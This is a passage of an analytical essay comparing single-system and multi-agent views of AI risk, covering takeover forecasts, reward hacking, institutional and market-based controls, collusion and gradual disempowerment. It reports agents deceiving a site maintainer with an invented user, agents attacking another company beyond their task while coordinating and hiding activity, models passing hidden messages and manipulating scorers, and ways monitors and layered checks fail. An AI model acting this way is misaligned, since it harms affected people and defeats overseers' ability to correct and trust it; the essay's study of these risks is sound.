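None of these milestones measures adoption. A machine could meet the broadest one while most offices worked as before, so a date of 2050 does not directly support the slow-diffusion forecast. The experts and superforecasters also answered before the October mathematics release and most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Anyone who bases forecasts on single-model performance should expect the respondents' dates to be earlier in the next survey.

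## What does each view imply for AI safety?

People who expect one AI system to pull ahead of everyone else have to worry about what it will do with its lead, while those who expect intelligence to stay spread across many agents and institutions have to worry about how these will treat each other and whether people will keep any influence over them. Both worries could be justified at once, but addressing them requires different research and different laws.

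### One system with the wrong goals

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast the following week, speaking in a personal capacity, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

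His reason starts from how developers train models. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. He and Hinton object that this teaches a model to get high scores, which is different from helping people, as Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*. Suppose a model has to write a program, and a grader checks it with five tests. A correct program passes all five, but so does one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the correct program, and it will favour cheating whenever cheating is easier to find. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and people get worse at noticing as the work becomes harder to check.

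Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute test of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on a public website to solve a challenge. When the person who maintained the site's code got in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for its request. This is good evidence that a model will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence that a model would seek power for goals of its own. Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, with no published calculation behind them. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

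If this is the danger, the remedy is to train, test and understand each model better. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Tests also have a weakness, because models can recognise them and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano said in a later lecture described by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Researchers therefore also try to work out a model's motives from its internal activity, though Tomašev and colleagues caution that such methods cannot yet replace behavioural tests.

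### Courts and markets for AI agents

Evans and colleagues, who expect an intelligence explosion spread over billions of people and agents, doubt that correcting models one at a time will be enough. They compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it cannot scale to that many agents. They propose institutional alignment instead, which means making AI behave well through roles, rules and mutual checks. Their example is the courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury may do, whoever holds those positions. They would likewise judge an AI agent by how well it performs its role.

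They apply the idea to government. An AI system at a labour department could check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups. One working for the courts could check whether another branch's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would check the government's in return. Without such systems, they warn, financial regulators will be using spreadsheets to police trading platforms that collude in ways too complicated for people to detect.

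The comparison leaves out that courts work partly because a judge who takes bribes can go to prison and the two attorneys want different outcomes. If copies of one model fill all three roles, punishment might not deter them and their goals might not conflict. Han's simulations of dishonest agents showed that an auditor also has to be able to recognise wrongdoing.

Tomašev and colleagues, who think general ability may first appear in a network of agents, describe such institutions in more detail. They propose a market for agents, separated from the open internet, with four layers of protection. For example, a pharmacy chain's agent might hire another company's agent to forecast demand for flu vaccine, and an attacker might have planted a web page with hidden instructions to inflate the forecast.

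1. The market's design limits what the forecasting agent can do. A directory links its cryptographic identity to its legal owner. Its registered role, "data analyst", lets it read sales figures but not make payments. The owner deposits a bond and loses it if the agent acts maliciously or negligently. A contract written as software releases the fee only if a separate AI judge approves the forecast, and a person has to approve any vaccine order before it leaves the market.
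2. Safety requirements apply to the agent itself. Before it could enter the market, it had to pass tests of its resistance to manipulation, and its owner had to show that overseers could shut it down. Filters search what it reads for hidden instructions, and may catch the attacker's page.
3. Monitoring covers many transactions at once. If a dozen forecasting agents read the page and all raise their forecasts on the same morning, software can slow or halt trading while human investigators use the logs to trace the change to its source.
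4. Regulation comes from outside the market. The law makes someone liable for any harm, insurers charge more for risky agents, and governments agree on common standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven.

The layers would also make it harder for an agent to invent a supporter, as Claude did, because every identity would have to lead back to a verified owner.

Tomašev and his co-authors acknowledge several weaknesses. Agents could overwhelm the people who approve their actions. Safety checks take time and computing power, so buyers may prefer less careful agents unless a safety certificate lets the careful ones charge more. Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could gain control of the directory and the enforcement software and switch the protections off. Many of the measures still need development. The authors nevertheless think a network may be easier to govern than a single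 AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one model's reasoning. That advantage disappears if the agents find other ways to communicate.

### An older plan for many narrow services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a forerunner of the four-layer plan, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. He argued that superhuman ability was more likely to come from many cooperating services than from one agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might improve the services themselves. Each would do a limited task and then stop. Together they could do what people want from a superintelligence, without any of them needing long-term goals.

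Today's agents partly fit this description. Companies give them defined tasks and limited permissions, and one agent often coordinates several others. But Drexler's services were specialists, whereas one general model can now translate, design a circuit or improve software, depending on its instructions.

Giving an AI a narrow task also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within that task. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI had assigned to a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for ways to beat the test. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment. Limits on a task therefore need to be enforced by something besides the instructions.

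### Harms that no agent intends

AI agents can do damage together even if each one works as its owner wishes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude.

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose one program always matches its rival's price, while the other always charges 27% more than its rival. Either rule could make sense for a seller, but together they raise the price by 27% each round, so a $100 book passes $24 million after 52 rounds.

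Collusion can arise in a similar way. Many petrol stations in Germany began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with competition. If one station cuts its price and the other's algorithm quickly matches the cut, the first gains few customers and both earn less. An algorithm that learns from profits can therefore learn to keep prices high without being told to collude.

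Small errors can add up as well. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer factual questions about the originals. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably lose less, but testing a single rewrite would not have shown how large the total loss could be.

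These cases show that agents can each behave safely and still produce an unsafe result together, but not that the result could be catastrophic. In the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it, and a temporary halt in trading helped to contain the damage. Hammond and colleagues accept that most research on AI collusion is speculative or concerns simple settings. They argue that outcomes could be worse with future agents that are faster, more capable and in charge of power grids or weapons.

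### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could also lose control slowly, without a sudden jump in ability or any plot by AI systems. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A customer can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it.

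If AI can do people's work more cheaply, they lose the income from it. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to represent them. These changes reinforce each other, because AI companies can spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion, while people with less income have less power to resist. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and many people cannot afford basic necessities.

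This argument holds even if every AI system obeys its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system is not enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed in a comment on LessWrong. He doubted that such a gradual loss was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what they intended. He was more worried about small groups of people using obedient AI to seize power.

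The objection is persuasive for people who own land or shares, since a loyal AI adviser could help them protect their interests. It is less persuasive for someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs. Good advice would not restore her bargaining power, so her income would depend on whether the government chose to support her. Norway shows that a state can get much of its revenue from oil and remain democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

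*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But voters who were losing their jobs might force governments to restrict AI long before they lost the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may also make it harder for people to coordinate. It is uncertain whether voters would act before that happened, and the outcome probably depends on how quickly jobs disappear.

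### Are many agents safer than one?

Evans and colleagues argue that fear of a single superintelligent mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. Their argument doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely, because many AI systems could take over together, just as an army can conquer a country that no soldier could conquer alone. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, if they behave from the outside in a coherent, goal-directed way. Christiano's definition of a takeover also refers to AI "systems", in the plural.

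Yudkowsky's reply is correct, but it applies only if the agents act coherently, which is roughly what the causal test for group agents is meant to detect. Human crowds often don't, as he argued from Kasparov's victory over the World team. AI agents may act more coherently because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, they can exchange information very fast and may be copies of one model, which would reduce conflicts among them. The same advantages would help them if they worked together against people.

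The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organise themselves. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. According to Basu, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and formed a hierarchy, with a leader that assigned jobs to the others. Roughly 700 joined the attack, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Investigators found that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. In a post with the same title as the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat the events of that summer as a sign that the danger is getting closer.

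The episode shows that a developer's intention is not enough to keep agents separate. It does not show that agents working for rival companies would unite, since these agents came from one developer and faced the same test. The outside investigators also saw only a small part of what happened and relied heavily on AI tools that made mistakes. In at least one case, an agent proposed contacting a real person through stolen access, another forbade it, and the first obeyed. But such restraint gives people no control, because the agents set the limits themselves and hid their activities from OpenAI.

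Copies can also fail together without communicating. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses. Suppose four safety checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four use the same model, and that model has a blind spot covering 5% of harmful actions, at least one in 20 gets past all four, even though each check could still miss only 10% in total. The four-layer plan has the same vulnerability because, as Tomašev and colleagues say, it depends on the layers failing in largely unrelated ways.

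Having AI systems audit each other creates further problems. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would earn high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, and never when told that people would. In another experiment they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but GPT-4's higher rate suggests that auditors cannot rely on reading everything agents tell each other.

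Defenders of the collective view can reply that multiple systems could at least check one another, whereas a single dominant system would have no equal to restrain it. This is a good argument for using different models in different roles, which Hammond and colleagues recommend. Corrections on X similarly need approval from people who usually disagree. Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could prevent collusion fairly easily by limiting how agents communicate and by varying their training and objectives. Hammond and colleagues answer that very few researchers have tested whether safety schemes withstand collusion.

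Relying on many human institutions has a weakness too. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut the system down, many people might not know whether the AI or the government was the real threat. Separate institutions can restrain an AI system only if at least one of them understands what is happening and has the power to act.

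### Where limited resources force a choice

Both views support much of the same work. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in their market to be aligned individually, so their proposal still needs the training and tests that the individual view recommends. Both views also support reliable shutdown, though in a network overseers must be able to stop both an agent and the tasks it has handed to others. Security against theft matters on either view, because a thief could run a stolen model outside any market or registry. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Logs that identify who is responsible for an agent's actions would help investigators whether one agent or many caused the harm.

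The views conflict over how many developers of advanced AI there should be. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous model. With ten independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, ten developers are eight times as risky as one. But if the safe models can contain the dangerous ones unless at least six of the ten are dangerous, the risk falls to about three in a million. Real developers copy each other's methods, so their failures would not be independent, and the benefit of having ten developers would be much smaller. The best number still depends on whether safe models could stop a dangerous one in time, and nobody has good evidence about that.

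Evaluators also have to divide their time between testing groups of models and examining single models in depth. They cannot test every combination thoroughly, since 20 models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A sensible place to start is with large groups of agents from a single developer, because the developer can run these tests without sharing secrets with competitors, and because the attack on Hugging Face came from a group of this kind.

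The order of work depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He thinks securing them would take at least a few months, and possibly six to 12. A working market for agents, with courts, insurers and international standards, would surely take longer. If he is roughly right that the danger has about a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, security, shutdown and tests of existing models should come first.

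None of these measures would prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for doing so. Any plan would have to deal with taxes, the ownership of AI companies and how to protect voters' influence. Economists and lawyers could do much of this work without taking staff away from research on AI models. The two efforts would still compete for money and politicians' attention. Politicians may find it hard to prepare for both a possible takeover next year and a loss of influence that takes several decades.
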